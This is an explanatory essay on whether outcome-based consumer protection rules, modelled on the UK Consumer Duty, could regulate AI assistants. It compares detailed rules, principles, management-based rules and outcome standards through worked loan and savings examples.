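# Outcome-based consumer protection rules as a model for regulating AI assistants

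## What are outcome-based rules, and why are they proposed for AI assistants?

Outcome-based rules are legal duties that name a result a business must bring about or prevent, and let the business choose the method. They are familiar in safety law. One provision of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, for example, requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, but does not list the hazards or the precautions. In consumer protection, the best-known example is the Consumer Duty, a set of rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that requires financial firms in the UK to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

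The FCA has confirmed that its existing rules apply to financial firms' use of AI and that it will not write separate ones, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In November 2026, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Rules written for banks, insurers and lenders are therefore now relevant to companies that make chatbots, which raises the question of whether similar rules could govern AI assistants more generally.

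### AI assistants and the companies behind them

An AI assistant is a conversational AI system that answers questions, gives advice or takes actions for a member of the public. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose examples, while a chatbot inside a bank's app is a narrower one. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model, and the deployer is the company that offers the assistant to the public. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. A bank that licenses a model and uses it to answer customers' questions is only a deployer.

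The distinction matters because the two companies control different things. The bank writes the assistant's instructions, connects it to account data and receives the complaints, but it usually cannot retrain the model. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate, divides the work further in a paper on AI agents by including system providers, who adapt a model's tools to a particular setting. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the DRCF also warns companies in the paper that "my agent did it" will not be a defence.

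People already ask AI assistants about money. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, reports that around 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools for financial advice. One in five UK adults are open to AI making decisions for them, and demand is strongest where the choice feels complex or the stakes are high, including in debt advice.

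### One harm, four duties

Suppose a woman with £4,000 of credit card debt and two missed payments asks an AI assistant how to get through the month. The assistant steers her towards a high-interest, five-year consolidation loan. Her monthly payment falls, but the total she must repay rises, and within a year she is in arrears again. Free debt advice would have served her better. A legislature could try to prevent this by imposing at least four kinds of duty.

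| Kind of duty | A version aimed at the unsuitable loan | What a supervisor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | Before an assistant names a loan, it must show the interest rate, the total repayable and a link to free debt advice. | Whether the three items appeared on the screen |
| Principle | A company offering an assistant must act in good faith towards its users. | Whether the company's conduct in the case at hand met that description |
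| Management-based rule | The company must identify how its assistant could harm users in debt, test for those harms before release and after each change of model, monitor the assistant in use, and record what it fixed. | Whether the plan, the tests and the records exist, and whether they are any good |
| Outcome standard | Users in financial difficulty must not end up, through the assistant, with borrowing that is unsuitable for them. | What borrowing users ended up with, and whether the assistant led them to it |

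A detailed rule names the act it requires or forbids. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a US study on safety rules for high-hazard industries, calls this type "micro-means" because it commands an action (a means) and aims at one contributor to the problem (the micro level). Such rules give clear instructions, and a supervisor can easily verify compliance. But they are less directly tied to the harm that prompted them. The company in the example would comply if its assistant showed all three items, even if the assistant still recommended the loan.

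A principle, such as good faith, is a broad duty whose meaning supervisors, ombudsmen and courts settle case by case. If the lender paid the company a commission that moved the loan to the top of the assistant's suggestions, they could fairly easily find bad faith. If there was no commission and the model simply produced a poor answer, bad faith is less clear, because the company may have behaved honestly throughout. Good faith concerns how the company acted, but the woman's debts might have grown either way.

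A management-based rule requires the company to plan, test and monitor, but prescribes neither the result nor the exact method. The National Academies sum up the usual obligation as "plan-do-act-check". Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that this approach can be effective where firms differ widely and results are relatively hard to monitor. Both conditions apply to AI assistants. They also identify a weakness, the ambiguity over what counts as good management. A company could run every test the rule demands and still miss the harm because none of its test cases resembled a person with two missed card payments.

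Under an outcome standard, the company's duty is to achieve a particular result for the consumer. To meet it, the company might stop its assistant from discussing loans with people in arrears, refer them to a debt charity, check affordability against their bank data, or pay the developer for a better model. The regulator does not have to choose among these measures. The company may even adopt the same disclosure that a detailed rule would have required. The National Academies give the example of maintenance staff putting out wet-floor signs to prevent slips. Liability for accidents can produce this habit without a rule requiring the signs.

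Outcome standards vary in how precisely they define the result. The version in the table targets the ultimate problem and leaves "unsuitable" open to interpretation. A narrower version might require that no more than one in a hundred users who mention missed payments take out a loan above a given interest rate through the assistant. The National Academies call the broad type "macro-ends" and the narrow type "micro-ends", and compare the narrow type to a limit on a factory's sulphur dioxide emissions. A supervisor with the right data can check the narrow version by counting. The broad version requires judgement about each borrower, but it covers harms that the drafters did not anticipate.

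### Mixed regimes and loose labels

A UK government study of goals-based and rules-based regulation found that pure versions of either are rare. Regulators supplement goals with non-binding guidelines or "safe harbours" (actions that the law accepts as compliance), and they add exceptions to prescriptive rules. In American car regulation, an example the National Academies use, one agency sets hundreds of standards for lights, brakes and other features. It also sets an average fuel economy for each manufacturer's fleet and lets the manufacturer decide how to reach it.

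The FCA's expectations of November 2026 also combine different kinds of rules. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA restates the Consumer Duty's requirement to avoid causing foreseeable harm, which concerns results. It asks firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls the risks require, which is close to a management-based rule. It also calls on AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of a model's financial information and advice, which is close to a detailed rule. Calling a regime outcome-based therefore means that it relies mainly on rules about results, though it may include other kinds.

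The terminology can be confusing. According to the National Academies, some professionals use "performance-based" for rules that set a measurable result, and others use it for rules that require a management programme. In a document that Pinsent Masons quotes, the FCA describes itself as both "principles-based and outcomes-focused". The two approaches are worth separating because, as the loan example shows, a company can act in good faith and still leave its users with bad loans.

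### Why assistants are hard to write rules for

Four features of AI assistants matter to a regulator who has to choose among these duties.

One is open-ended use. Mills contrasts current AI models with the older systems that financial firms use for credit scoring and fraud detection, many of which had well-defined tasks and behaved predictably in use. Today's general-purpose models can take on tasks that nobody designed them for. A loan comparison website deals with loans, but the woman in the example may have opened the same assistant that morning for help with her child's homework. A rule-maker cannot list in advance all the conversations in which debt will come up. The product's functions can also grow after launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that an application that at first only presents financial information could later gain functions that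 bring it under regulation.

An assistant may also answer similar questions differently, depending on the wording, the context and the settings. A supervisor who reads a bank's loan leaflet knows what every customer saw, but a single transcript is weak evidence of what other users were told. The supervisor therefore has to look at many conversations to find out how often the assistant goes wrong, and for whom. Mills observes that this variation may be acceptable in drafting or analysis but is harder to justify where firms need consistent treatment and a clear audit trail.

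A certificate that an AI assistant behaves well would also go out of date quickly. Developers released more than 20 frontier models (those at the leading edge of capability) between late 2025, when Mills began work, and July 2026, when the review appeared. When a deployer switches to a new model, a safeguard that worked with the old one may stop working. Even an unaltered model can become less reliable as products, fraud patterns and consumer behaviour change, a problem known as model drift.

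Finally, assistants are gaining the ability to act. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* describes an AI agent as one that can assess a goal, plan the steps and carry them out, whereas ordinary generative AI responds to queries. Mills describes a five-level "autonomy spectrum", from AI as a human's tool to AI that acts within agreed limits while a human monitors. At the low end, the assistant explains to the woman what an interest rate is. Further along, it prepares the loan application and waits for her approval. At the far end, it takes out the loan under permissions she granted weeks earlier, and she finds out afterwards. In that case, a mandatory warning before the decision loses most of its value, because no human is reading when the assistant takes out the loan.

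### The case for and the case against

Outcome standards are appealing largely because they can still apply after a change in technology that would make a disclosure rule no longer fit. A duty to keep people in difficulty out of unsuitable borrowing, for example, applies equally to a text chat, a voice assistant and an agent with access to a bank account. Outcome standards also require companies to work out the method, and companies generally know more about their own systems than regulators do.

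The FCA's leadership holds this view. Its chief executive, Rathi (2026), said in the speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that legislation would never keep up with technology, and recalled that Buy Now Pay Later credit took about six years to come within the FCA's perimeter (the activities that legally require its authorisation). He had already told a podcast that the move to an outcomes-based approach would mean fewer rules (Insurance Times, 2026), but he said in the speech that some areas would still need detailed ones. Mills regards the outcomes-based approach as the right basis for the FCA's work on AI, though he helped to build the Consumer Duty and is not a disinterested judge of it. Businesses have also told UK regulators that they want an approach to agents that "regulates for outcomes", according to the law firm Wiggin.

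The most common complaint against outcome standards is uncertainty. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that a company following a detailed rule can be confident it has complied, whereas regulators who set a performance standard do not always make clear what would satisfy it. Members of TheCityUK, an industry body for financial and professional services, have asked for clarity on how the Consumer Duty applies to specific uses of AI, particularly where unregulated technology companies are involved. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* reports that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to publish comprehensive and practical guidance by the end of the year. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice.

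UK Finance (2025), the banking trade association, warned against introducing additional regulation and guidance on agents too early. Guidance helps firms, but each piece that they come to treat as binding moves an outcome standard closer to a detailed rule.

Outcomes are also hard to measure. Whether the loan was unsuitable depends on the woman's income, her other debts and what she would have done without the assistant. The deployer may know none of this, especially if she took the loan on another company's website. Firms and other organisations that responded to the Mills Review broadly supported the Consumer Duty, but they expected personalised and partly automated decisions to make it harder to show that customers had understood a product or received fair value.

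If a regulator settles on an outcome metric, a number that serves as evidence of whether consumers got the intended result, companies have a reason to game it by improving the number without improving the result. For example, a company could meet the narrow standard of one in a hundred users by having its assistant end the conversation whenever somebody mentions a missed payment. The figure would fall, but the woman with the card debt would get no help.

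## What does the UK Consumer Duty require of firms?

The Consumer Duty grew out of a debate over whether financial firms should owe their customers a duty of care. The Financial Services Act 2021 required the FCA to consult on the question and to make any resulting rules by 31 July 2022, according to *A new Consumer Duty* (2022), the FCA policy statement that introduced the final rules. The Duty took effect on 31 July 2023 for products still on sale, and a year later for closed products, which firms no longer sell but some customers still hold.

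The binding rules are in *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, a chapter of the FCA's Handbook. *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) explains how the regulator interprets them and gives examples of good and poor practice. In the guidance, "must" means that a rule requires something, "should" means that a firm ought to consider a step, and "could" introduces one of several ways to comply.

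A savings account shows how the parts of the Duty work together. Suppose a bank plans an easy-access account that pays 4.5% interest in the first year and 1.5% after that, while competing accounts pay 3.5% throughout. A saver with £10,000 earns £450 in the first year, £100 more than she would elsewhere. She comes out ahead if she then moves her money, but if she forgets, she earns £150 instead of £350 in each later year.

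### Principle 12 and the cross-cutting rules

The core of the Duty is Principle 12, which requires a firm to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Where it applies, it replaces two older, less demanding principles, one on treating customers fairly and one on communicating clearly. The Duty protects prospective customers as well as existing ones. A firm can also owe it to people who are not its clients, if the firm determines or materially influences the outcomes they get.

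"Good outcomes" could mean many things, so the FCA sets three cross-cutting rules for how firms must act at every stage, from design to after-sales service. These rules define the full extent of what Principle 12 requires.

A firm must act in good faith, which the FCA describes as being honest, dealing fairly and openly, and acting consistently with customers' reasonable expectations. A bank may still seek a profit, and it does not become a fiduciary (someone bound to put a client's interests before their own). But it would act in bad faith if it designed a savings account to exploit savers' inertia. The guidance gives other examples of bad faith, including using algorithms that leave some groups systematically worse off without an objective justification.

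A firm must also avoid causing foreseeable harm by what it does or fails to do. The FCA treats harm as foreseeable if a prudent firm acting reasonably could predict or expect it. For example, banks know that many people leave their savings where they are, so they can foresee the lost interest before anyone opens an account. Because a bank has a continuing relationship with its savers, it must also watch for new sources of harm for as long as they hold the account. A firm does not have to remove risks that are part of a product, such as repossession under a mortgage, if it reasonably believes that customers understood and accepted them.

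The remaining cross-cutting rule requires firms to enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. A firm that sells a product without advice can normally assume its customers want to use the product and enjoy its full benefits. For a cash ISA, a tax-free savings account, the FCA suggests the objective is to keep savings safe and maintain or improve their value. The same assumption seems reasonable for the account in the example. However, the bank does not have to tell savers that another bank pays more.

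### The standard of a prudent firm

All these obligations require a firm to do what one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm that carries on the same activity with the same product and takes appropriate account of its customers' needs. This test is objective, so a firm cannot defend itself merely by showing that it sincerely believed it had done enough.

The standard varies with the circumstances. The FCA expects more care where a product is risky or complex, where customers have little financial knowledge, and when they are especially exposed to harm, such as when they fall into arrears. It expects less from a firm with little influence over the result. One reasonable solution is not always enough. A firm should also consider whether it works for all the customers it affects and, if not, what else might help the rest. For example, a reminder in a bank's app may be a reasonable way to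 reach most savers, but it will not reach those who do not have the app.

The test takes account of what the firm knew, or could reasonably have known, when it acted. If competing rates unexpectedly rose to 6% six months after the launch, the bank would not have breached the Duty by launching the account, though it would need to consider the change when it next reviewed the product. Customers also remain free to make poor decisions. If a saver understands that her rate has fallen and insists on staying, the bank does not have to stop her.

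### Designing and pricing the account

More detailed rules cover four areas that the FCA calls "outcomes": products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. They spell out some, but not all, of what the cross-cutting rules require, so a firm that has followed all four sets can still be in breach if it causes foreseeable harm in some other way.

The rules on products and services divide firms into manufacturers, which create, issue or operate a product, and distributors, which sell, recommend or otherwise provide it. One firm can be both. In the example, the bank is the manufacturer. It sells the account through its own app and branches and through a savings platform, which is a distributor. The platform is a separate regulated company whose website offers accounts from several banks.

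Before the launch, the bank must put the account through an approval process. It has to specify a target market, meaning the customers whose needs, characteristics and objectives the product is meant to serve. A broad definition may be enough for a simple product, but the FCA suggests checking it by asking whether any group might suffer harm. In this case, people who rarely look at their savings would. The bank could aim the account at savers who are likely to move their money after a year, or change the account so that customers who forget lose less money.

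The bank must then test the design. Every product needs a qualitative assessment, and some also need a quantitative one, depending on the type of product and the risk of harm. The bank might use records from earlier accounts with introductory rates to estimate how many savers would still hold the account in the second year. If the tests show that the account does not meet the target market's needs, the bank must not launch it.

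At this stage the bank must also consider customers with "characteristics of vulnerability", such as poor health or low financial capability, which can make harm more likely. In the FCA's 2020 survey, 46% of UK adults, or 24 million people, had at least one such characteristic. The bank does not have to identify every vulnerable saver, but it should make it easy for people to disclose their needs and train its staff to notice signs of difficulty. Excluding vulnerable people from a product that might suit them would probably breach the requirement of good faith.

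Firms must also assess whether their products offer fair value, meaning that the amount a customer pays is reasonable relative to the benefits. They must consider the product's nature, quality and limitations, the expected total price, and whether vulnerable customers are less likely to get fair value. The price includes anything customers must give up besides money, such as personal data. Firms may also consider their own costs and the market rate for similar products, but they cannot use customers' opinions about value as a substitute for the assessment.

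A savings account may have no fee, so the assessment depends largely on the interest rate. The FCA says that firms need not pay the same rate on all their older deposit accounts but should check that each rate provides fair value in the context of the product. It also accepts clear, upfront discounts for new customers, but it regards "price walking", in which a firm raises the price for loyal customers over time, as a breach where some groups overpay significantly. An introductory savings rate partly resembles both practices. The bank discloses the later fall in the rate from the start, as with an upfront discount, but customers who fail to notice the fall may bear most of the cost, as with price walking.

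The bank must be satisfied that the account will offer fair value for a reasonably foreseeable period, so it cannot rely only on the generous first year. The rules do not specify whether 1.5% is too low, but the bank would have to explain why that rate is reasonable when competitors pay 3.5%, perhaps by pointing to better service or higher costs. If its only explanation is that many savers will not notice, the account is unlikely to pass the fair value test.

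### Responsibility along the chain

The bank must choose suitable distributors and give them enough information about the account and its target market. The platform must obtain that information, sell the account consistently with it, and ensure that its own charges do not make a fair product poor value. On request, it must give the bank relevant information for product reviews, including sales figures where appropriate. Two firms that design a product together must divide their responsibilities in a written agreement.

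Firms in the same distribution chain do not normally have to police each other. In an example from the FCA, a third party offers a lender's loans to people buying furniture and electronics. The lender is not responsible for the third party's compliance, but it must act if it finds that the loans are reaching people outside the target market. A firm must also notify the FCA if it learns that another firm in the chain is not, or may not be, complying.

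A firm's responsibility depends on its actual influence as well as its contract. In the FCA's view, a company that only provides IT systems does not have a material influence, so the Duty does not apply to it. A bank that outsources its customer service remains responsible for what the supplier does on its behalf.

### Explaining the account and letting savers leave

The bank's communications must meet savers' information needs, be likely to be understood, and equip them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. Separate banking rules also require a summary box that states each interest rate and explains when it applies. The bank could fill in the box correctly and still breach the Duty if savers did not understand that their rate would fall.

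This is why firms must test important communications where appropriate. The bank could show its sales page to a sample of people from the target market and ask them how much they would earn in month thirteen. The FCA describes a firm that found through testing that customers struggled with the various rates on a savings product, and then simplified the product itself by reducing the number of rates and conditions. The FCA also cites work by the Behavioural Insights Team, a UK research organisation, in which presenting key contract terms in a question-and-answer format improved understanding of them by 36%.

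The same requirement covers timing. A saver who understood the rates on the day she opened the account may have forgotten them a year later. The FCA suggests that firms could send a prompt before an introductory offer ends. It does not prescribe a date or wording, but the prompt must reach savers early enough for them to compare their options. When the bank deals with a customer one-to-one, in a branch, by phone or in another interactive dialogue, it must, where appropriate, tailor what it says and ask whether the customer has understood.

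The rules on consumer support then require the bank to let savers act on what they have learned. It cannot create unreasonable barriers to moving money, closing the account or complaining. A bank that opens accounts online in five minutes but makes savers visit a branch to close them would probably be in breach. However, firms must include "appropriate friction", such as a pause or a warning, where customers need time to consider a risk.

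### Monitoring and the annual board review

After the launch, the bank must regularly monitor its customers' outcomes. The FCA requires firms to have enough information to determine whether products meet customers' needs and provide fair value, and whether customers have the right information for their decisions and receive the support they need. Firms must also be able to identify whether one group of customers is getting different outcomes from another. When they find a failure, they must look for its root cause.

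The FCA does not prescribe a standard set of figures for this monitoring, but it says that complaints data alone is not enough. With the savings account, customers who have not noticed a fall in their rate are unlikely to complain. The FCA also suggests that firms ask whether they analyse customer outcomes in as much detail as potential sales. A bank that can target advertisements by age and account balance would struggle to explain why it could not monitor outcomes by the same categories.

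Suppose the bank expected 60% of savers to move their money within three months of the rate falling, but only 25% do. Among those who opened their accounts in a branch, the figure is 8%. Under the FCA's guidance on communications, a response well below what a firm reasonably expected suggests that customers did not understand the message. But when the bank investigates, it finds that it sent the reminder only through its app, which most of the branch customers had never installed.

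At least once a year, the bank's board must review and approve a report on customer outcomes that includes these findings, confirm whether it is satisfied that the bank is complying with the Duty, and assess whether the bank's future strategy is consistent with it. The board must also agree what to do about any poor outcomes. The FCA can ask for the report and the data behind it. Senior managers must take responsibility for their part in complying with the Duty, and most employees of banks and similar firms are personally obliged to act to deliver good outcomes.

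### Remedies and the lack of a right to sue

Once the bank knows that branch customers missed the reminder, it must take appropriate action, such as writing to them by post, offering a simple way to switch to a better account, or raising the lower rate. If it concludes that 1.5% is not fair value, it must address the value of the account itself rather than just improve the reminder.

The bank must also consider redress for savers who have already lost money because of its failure, even if none of them has complained. It has to investigate, decide on a fair remedy, explain the harm to the savers and tell them they can complain if they disagree. The rules set no formula, but the bank could reasonably compare what each saver earned with what she could have earned elsewhere. For someone with £10,000 who missed three months at 3.5%, the difference is about £50. A saver who read the reminder, understood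 it and stayed would have a weaker case, because customers are still responsible for their own choices under the Duty.

If the bank refuses to pay, the saver can take her complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. The FCA expects firms to apply relevant ombudsman decisions to similar cases. It considers a firm to be acting in bad faith if the firm waits for another decision before paying redress it already owes.

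The saver cannot sue the bank for breaching the Duty. In 2022 the FCA decided not to attach a private right of action "at this time", which it presented as one of several steps to reduce the risk of unintended consequences, such as firms withdrawing products from higher-risk customers. Industry respondents welcomed the decision, while some consumer organisations, including the FCA's own Financial Services Consumer Panel, were disappointed. The threat of lawsuits over a standard as open as "good outcomes" could make firms overcautious, but without it customers depend on the ombudsman and on the FCA's willingness to act. Customers can still bring other legal claims, such as for breach of contract.

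### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The basic structure has not changed since 2023, but the FCA has been adding guidance and reconsidering the Duty's scope. Between February 2024 and January 2026, it published ten sets of good and poor practice, on subjects including board reports, vulnerable customers and the design of online journeys. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty* (2026) reports that the FCA added guidance in February 2026 to help smaller firms with their board reports, but still expects them to deliver the same standard of outcomes. The FCA has also consulted on how the Duty should apply to crypto firms, which will need authorisation from 25 October 2027, according to Mondaq's *Consumer duty and cryptoassets FCA guidance consultation* (2026).

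The larger changes are still proposals. The government asked the FCA to report on how the Duty applies to wholesale firms, which mainly serve other businesses, after concerns that it had become too burdensome for them. In September 2025, the FCA promised to consult on where the Duty should apply (Nazir, 2025, *FCA to consult on Consumer Duty scope and exemptions*). The consultation, set out in *CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (FCA, 2026), ran from 29 June to 18 September 2026. The FCA expects to make any new rules in the first quarter of 2027, so the existing rules remain in force.

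Linklaters' *Consumer Duty refined* (2026) describes the main proposals. With a few exceptions, the Duty would cover only customers who ordinarily live or have their business in the UK, and it would exclude several business-to-business services. Where several firms design a product, the FCA would distinguish between primary and secondary manufacturers, and firms could reasonably rely on information from others in the chain. Firms would no longer need standalone board reports and could include the same material in their ordinary governance reporting.

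Little would change for the savings account. The bank would still have to assess value, monitor outcomes and put failures right, although a saver living in Spain would probably lose the Duty's protection. The proposals matter more to firms that are several steps away from the customer. Linklaters is sceptical about how much the Duty adds for some of these firms. It suggests that many readers will see evidence that the Duty adds little in an FCA case study about a manufacturer of complex investments that already follows other product rules.

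### How far is the Duty an outcome standard?

The Duty contains several kinds of rule that a legislature could apply to the unsuitable loan, and it supplements others.

| Requirement | Kind of duty it most resembles | What the savings bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Act in good faith | Principle | Deal honestly and openly with savers |
| Avoid foreseeable harm and provide fair value | Outcome standard, subject to reasonableness | Prevent avoidable losses and offer a reasonable return |
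| Approve, test, monitor and report | Management-based rule | Find out who stays on the lower rate, and why |
| Provide a summary box (from separate banking rules) | Detailed rule | State each rate and when it applies |

Much of the Duty's text concerns processes, so one could argue that it is a management-based rule, despite its ambitious title. The FCA says that Principle 12 does not mean that individual customers will always get good outcomes. The principle requires firms to "act to deliver" good outcomes, which is less than a promise to deliver them.

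Even so, good processes do not guarantee compliance. A bank with complete records and an approved board report would still be in breach if its account did not offer fair value and a prudent firm would have realised this. The monitoring rules also require a firm to take appropriate action if it finds its customers getting poor outcomes. The Duty is therefore best understood as a duty of reasonable care directed at outcomes. Customer outcomes are the purpose of the rules and important evidence, but they do not by themselves decide whether a firm has complied.

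A second bank might launch an identical account but send reminders by post as well as through its app, test the wording, and follow up with savers who do not respond. Some would still forget and lose £200 a year, as the first bank's customers did. Both banks would have failed those savers under a pure outcome standard, but under the Consumer Duty the first bank is probably in breach and the second probably is not, provided that the lower rate is fair value and the bank keeps looking for ways to reach the people who have not moved.

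## When do outcome standards work better than detailed rules?

To tell the two savings banks apart, a supervisor has to read each bank's reminders, look at how the bank tested them, and judge what else a prudent bank would have tried. Under a detailed rule, such as a duty to post every saver a letter 30 days before the introductory rate ends, the supervisor would only need to check the mailing records. But before writing that rule, the regulator would have to establish that a letter was the right measure, that 30 days was the right interval, and that neither would become outdated as savers moved to apps.

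Outcome standards generally work better when circumstances vary and change too quickly for anyone to specify the right method in advance, provided the regulator can find out what happened to consumers and hold a company responsible. Detailed rules work better when the same question comes up often and the right answer doesn't change. AI assistants raise both kinds of question.

### The cost of deciding in advance

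*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the best-known economic analysis of this choice, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas courts and regulators give a standard its content afterwards. "Standards" here include principles such as good faith as well as broad outcome standards. A narrow outcome standard, such as a limit of one in a hundred users taking out a high-interest loan, is closer to a rule because the regulator has chosen the threshold in advance.

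Rules cost more to write, since somebody has to study the problem and decide on the answer. Standards cost more to apply, since companies, their lawyers and the regulator have to work out the answer in each case. An invented example shows how the two costs trade off. A regulator wants to stop AI assistants from steering people in debt towards unsuitable loans. A detailed rule would cost £10 million to research and draft, and £100 to apply to each case. An outcome standard would cost £1 million to write and £1,000 per case, because an investigator has to look into the borrower's circumstances. For *n* cases, the totals are:

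- Detailed rule: £10,000,000 + £100*n*
- Outcome standard: £1,000,000 + £1,000*n*

The rule costs £9 million more than the standard at the start but saves £900 on each case, so it is cheaper overall only if there are more than 10,000 cases.

This assumes that the regulator writes the rule only once. If new kinds of assistant force a complete rewrite every year, the regulator pays the £10 million five times in five years, while the wording of the standard can stay the same.

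| Cases over five years | Outcome standard | Rule written once | Rule rewritten every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | £3m | £10.2m | £50.2m |
| 50,000 | £51m | £15m | £55m |
| 1,000,000 | £1,001m | £110m | £150m |

Rewriting the rules every year raises the break-even point from 10,000 cases to about 54,000. Each version after the first adds about 11,000 cases, the number it must settle before going out of date to be worth writing.

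Whether the large number of conversations AI assistants hold favours rules, as in the bottom row, depends on what counts as a case. If the regulator or an ombudsman has to judge each borrower's complaint separately, there could be a very large number of cases. But a single set of instructions may determine how an assistant responds to everyone who mentions a missed payment. A supervisor who examines the instructions of 300 deployers, along with a sample of conversations from each, has 300 larger cases rather than millions of small ones. Even at £10,000 each, these would cost £3 million, which is less than the cost of drafting the rule.

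The cost of applying the standard to each case could also fall. If software could review borrowers' circumstances well enough to cut it to £150, the break-even point for a rule written once would rise to 180,000 cases. Precedent also lowers the cost. Once an ombudsman has decided that a certain kind of loan is unsuitable for people in arrears, similar cases later need less investigation. This makes the standard more like a rule, though a precedent about a text chatbot may not help much with an agent that applies for loans by itself.

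Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, so a clear rule may change behaviour more than a standard whose meaning becomes clear only later. This matters most for small deployers. A large bank can pay lawyers to predict how the FCA will judge its assistant, while a credit union considering a licensed chatbot may guess or decide not to offer one.

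Detailed rules also have a reputation for fitting individual cases badly. A ban on naming any loan to someone with two missed payments would stop an assistant from mentioning a cheap credit union loan that would help, and would do nothing for someone with one missed payment and much larger debts. Kaplow separates this problem from the question of when the law's content is decided, because lawmakers can write a rule with many exceptions and courts can apply a standard crudely. A fair comparison is therefore between a rule and a standard of similar complexity. A rule that covered most of what people ask an assistant about debt would cost far more than a single mandatory warning.

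Standards give companies an advantage that the calculation leaves out. Where the law requires only reasonable care, a company can exaggerate how much a safeguard would cost, and the regulator may not know enough about the system to contradict it. A rule that requires the safeguard avoids this argument once it is in force, although the company can still raise it when the regulator consults on the rule.

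### Can a broad duty be more certain than a rule?

Kaplow's comparison assumes that companies can predict how a rule will apply more easily than how a standard will. This is the usual view among lawyers. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for example, thought it wise to govern conduct by rules as much as possible because rules are more certain.

*Rules and Principles* (Braithwaite, 2002) argues that detailed rules give more certainty than principles when an activity is simple and stable and does not involve large economic interests, but that principles can give more when the activity is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake. In such fields, companies can afford advisers who look for gaps between the rules. The regulator closes each gap with another rule, which interacts with the old ones in unplanned ways. Eventually, a lawyer who can explain any single rule cannot say with confidence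 whether a new product is lawful.

A regulator might require any AI assistant that recommends a loan to show the total amount repayable. A deployer could then change its assistant to "list options" instead of recommending one. If the regulator extended the rule to lists, another deployer could launch an agent that fills in the application without listing anything. An outcome standard would cover all three designs, and deployers could check each design against it before launch.

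Braithwaite bases his support for this view partly on his research on nursing homes. Australian inspectors worked from 31 broad standards, one of which called for a homelike environment, while American inspectors had more than 500 federal rules. Braithwaite and his colleagues found that the Australian ratings were more consistent, though many people would expect the opposite. American inspectors could not properly check hundreds of items in one visit, so each concentrated on some and neglected others. The Australians had few enough standards to consider all of them, and they discussed the evidence with one another and with the staff.

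The finding is good evidence that a long list of precise rules can produce unpredictable results. It is weaker evidence about rapid change, since nursing homes change more slowly than AI models. The finding also depends on people sharing an understanding of what the broad words mean. Braithwaite prefers a binding principle, supported by non-binding rules and regular discussion between the regulator and those it regulates. The FCA has something like this with banks, through its guidance, examples of good and poor practice, and supervisors' long acquaintance with the firms. It has much less shared history with the companies that develop general-purpose assistants.

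Non-binding rules may become binding in practice. Some members of TheCityUK want worked examples from the FCA, but others fear that firms and supervisors would treat the examples as requirements. A company that relies on such examples may also stop looking for better methods of its own.

### How broad duties work in practice

Much of what is known about broad financial duties comes from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, which promoted "more principles-based" regulation in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Black analyses this period in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008). She writes about principles rather than outcome standards, but the FSA's approach included a focus on outcomes, and the Consumer Duty uses similarly open terms.

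In one of her cases, the FSA used broad duties to penalise trades that broke no specific rule because nobody had imagined the strategy behind them. Traders at Citigroup in London built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, across several markets. They then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The FSA fined the bank £4 million and made it give up nearly £10 million in profit, relying only on two principles about due care and the proper organisation of a firm's affairs.

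Against this, Black identifies seven paradoxes, ways in which principles can produce the opposite of what their supporters intend. Several concern meaning. For example, a general phrase can acquire a precise meaning that only insiders know. The rules of AIM, London's junior stock market, set no minimum for the share of a company offered to the public, but the exchange looked for at least 10%. Plain wording is meant to help firms understand their duties, yet the FSA explained its principle on treating customers fairly in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff studied each one for hints. A new developer of AI assistants could face both problems, because the practical meaning of an apparently simple duty may lie in years of regulatory correspondence with banks.

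Letting firms choose their own methods can also lead them to behave alike. If they do not know what the regulator will accept, they choose the most cautious option or buy the same compliance system from the same consultants. For AI assistants, the cautious option is often a refusal. If every deployer had its assistant answer questions about debt with "I can't give financial advice", the outcome standard would produce the same uniformity as a detailed rule.

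If a regulator never enforces a principle, firms learn to ignore it, but if the regulator punishes every misjudgement, they demand detailed rules to protect themselves. Firms also complain of being judged with hindsight. After British firms had mis-sold personal pensions for years without any regulatory action, the regulator of the time relied on broadly worded duties to order a review, and was accused of changing the law retrospectively. It had enough political support to continue, but a regulator might not if it acted against a popular AI assistant for a practice it had tolerated in earlier versions.

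Broad duties also depend on the people in a firm who interpret them. Black cites a PwC survey in which over 40% of financial institutions said their systems for managing operational risk, which includes legal and compliance risk, were significantly less developed than those for market or credit risk. She also raises the ethical concern that a principle is supposed to make managers ask whether something is right, but uncertainty about its meaning can lead them to calculate the odds of getting caught instead. The approach requires trust between firms and the regulator, which it can strengthen but cannot create alone.

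These are serious problems, but Black argues that detailed rules do not necessarily avoid them. Regulators with precise rulebooks can also be timid, and firms with weak compliance departments break precise rules too. She also observes that targets are a form of outcome, and that firms can game a precise target as easily as a detailed rule, whereas a duty to act fairly is harder to game. After the crisis, Black (2010) concluded in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* that the reputation of principles had been badly damaged and that detailed rules had not fared much better.

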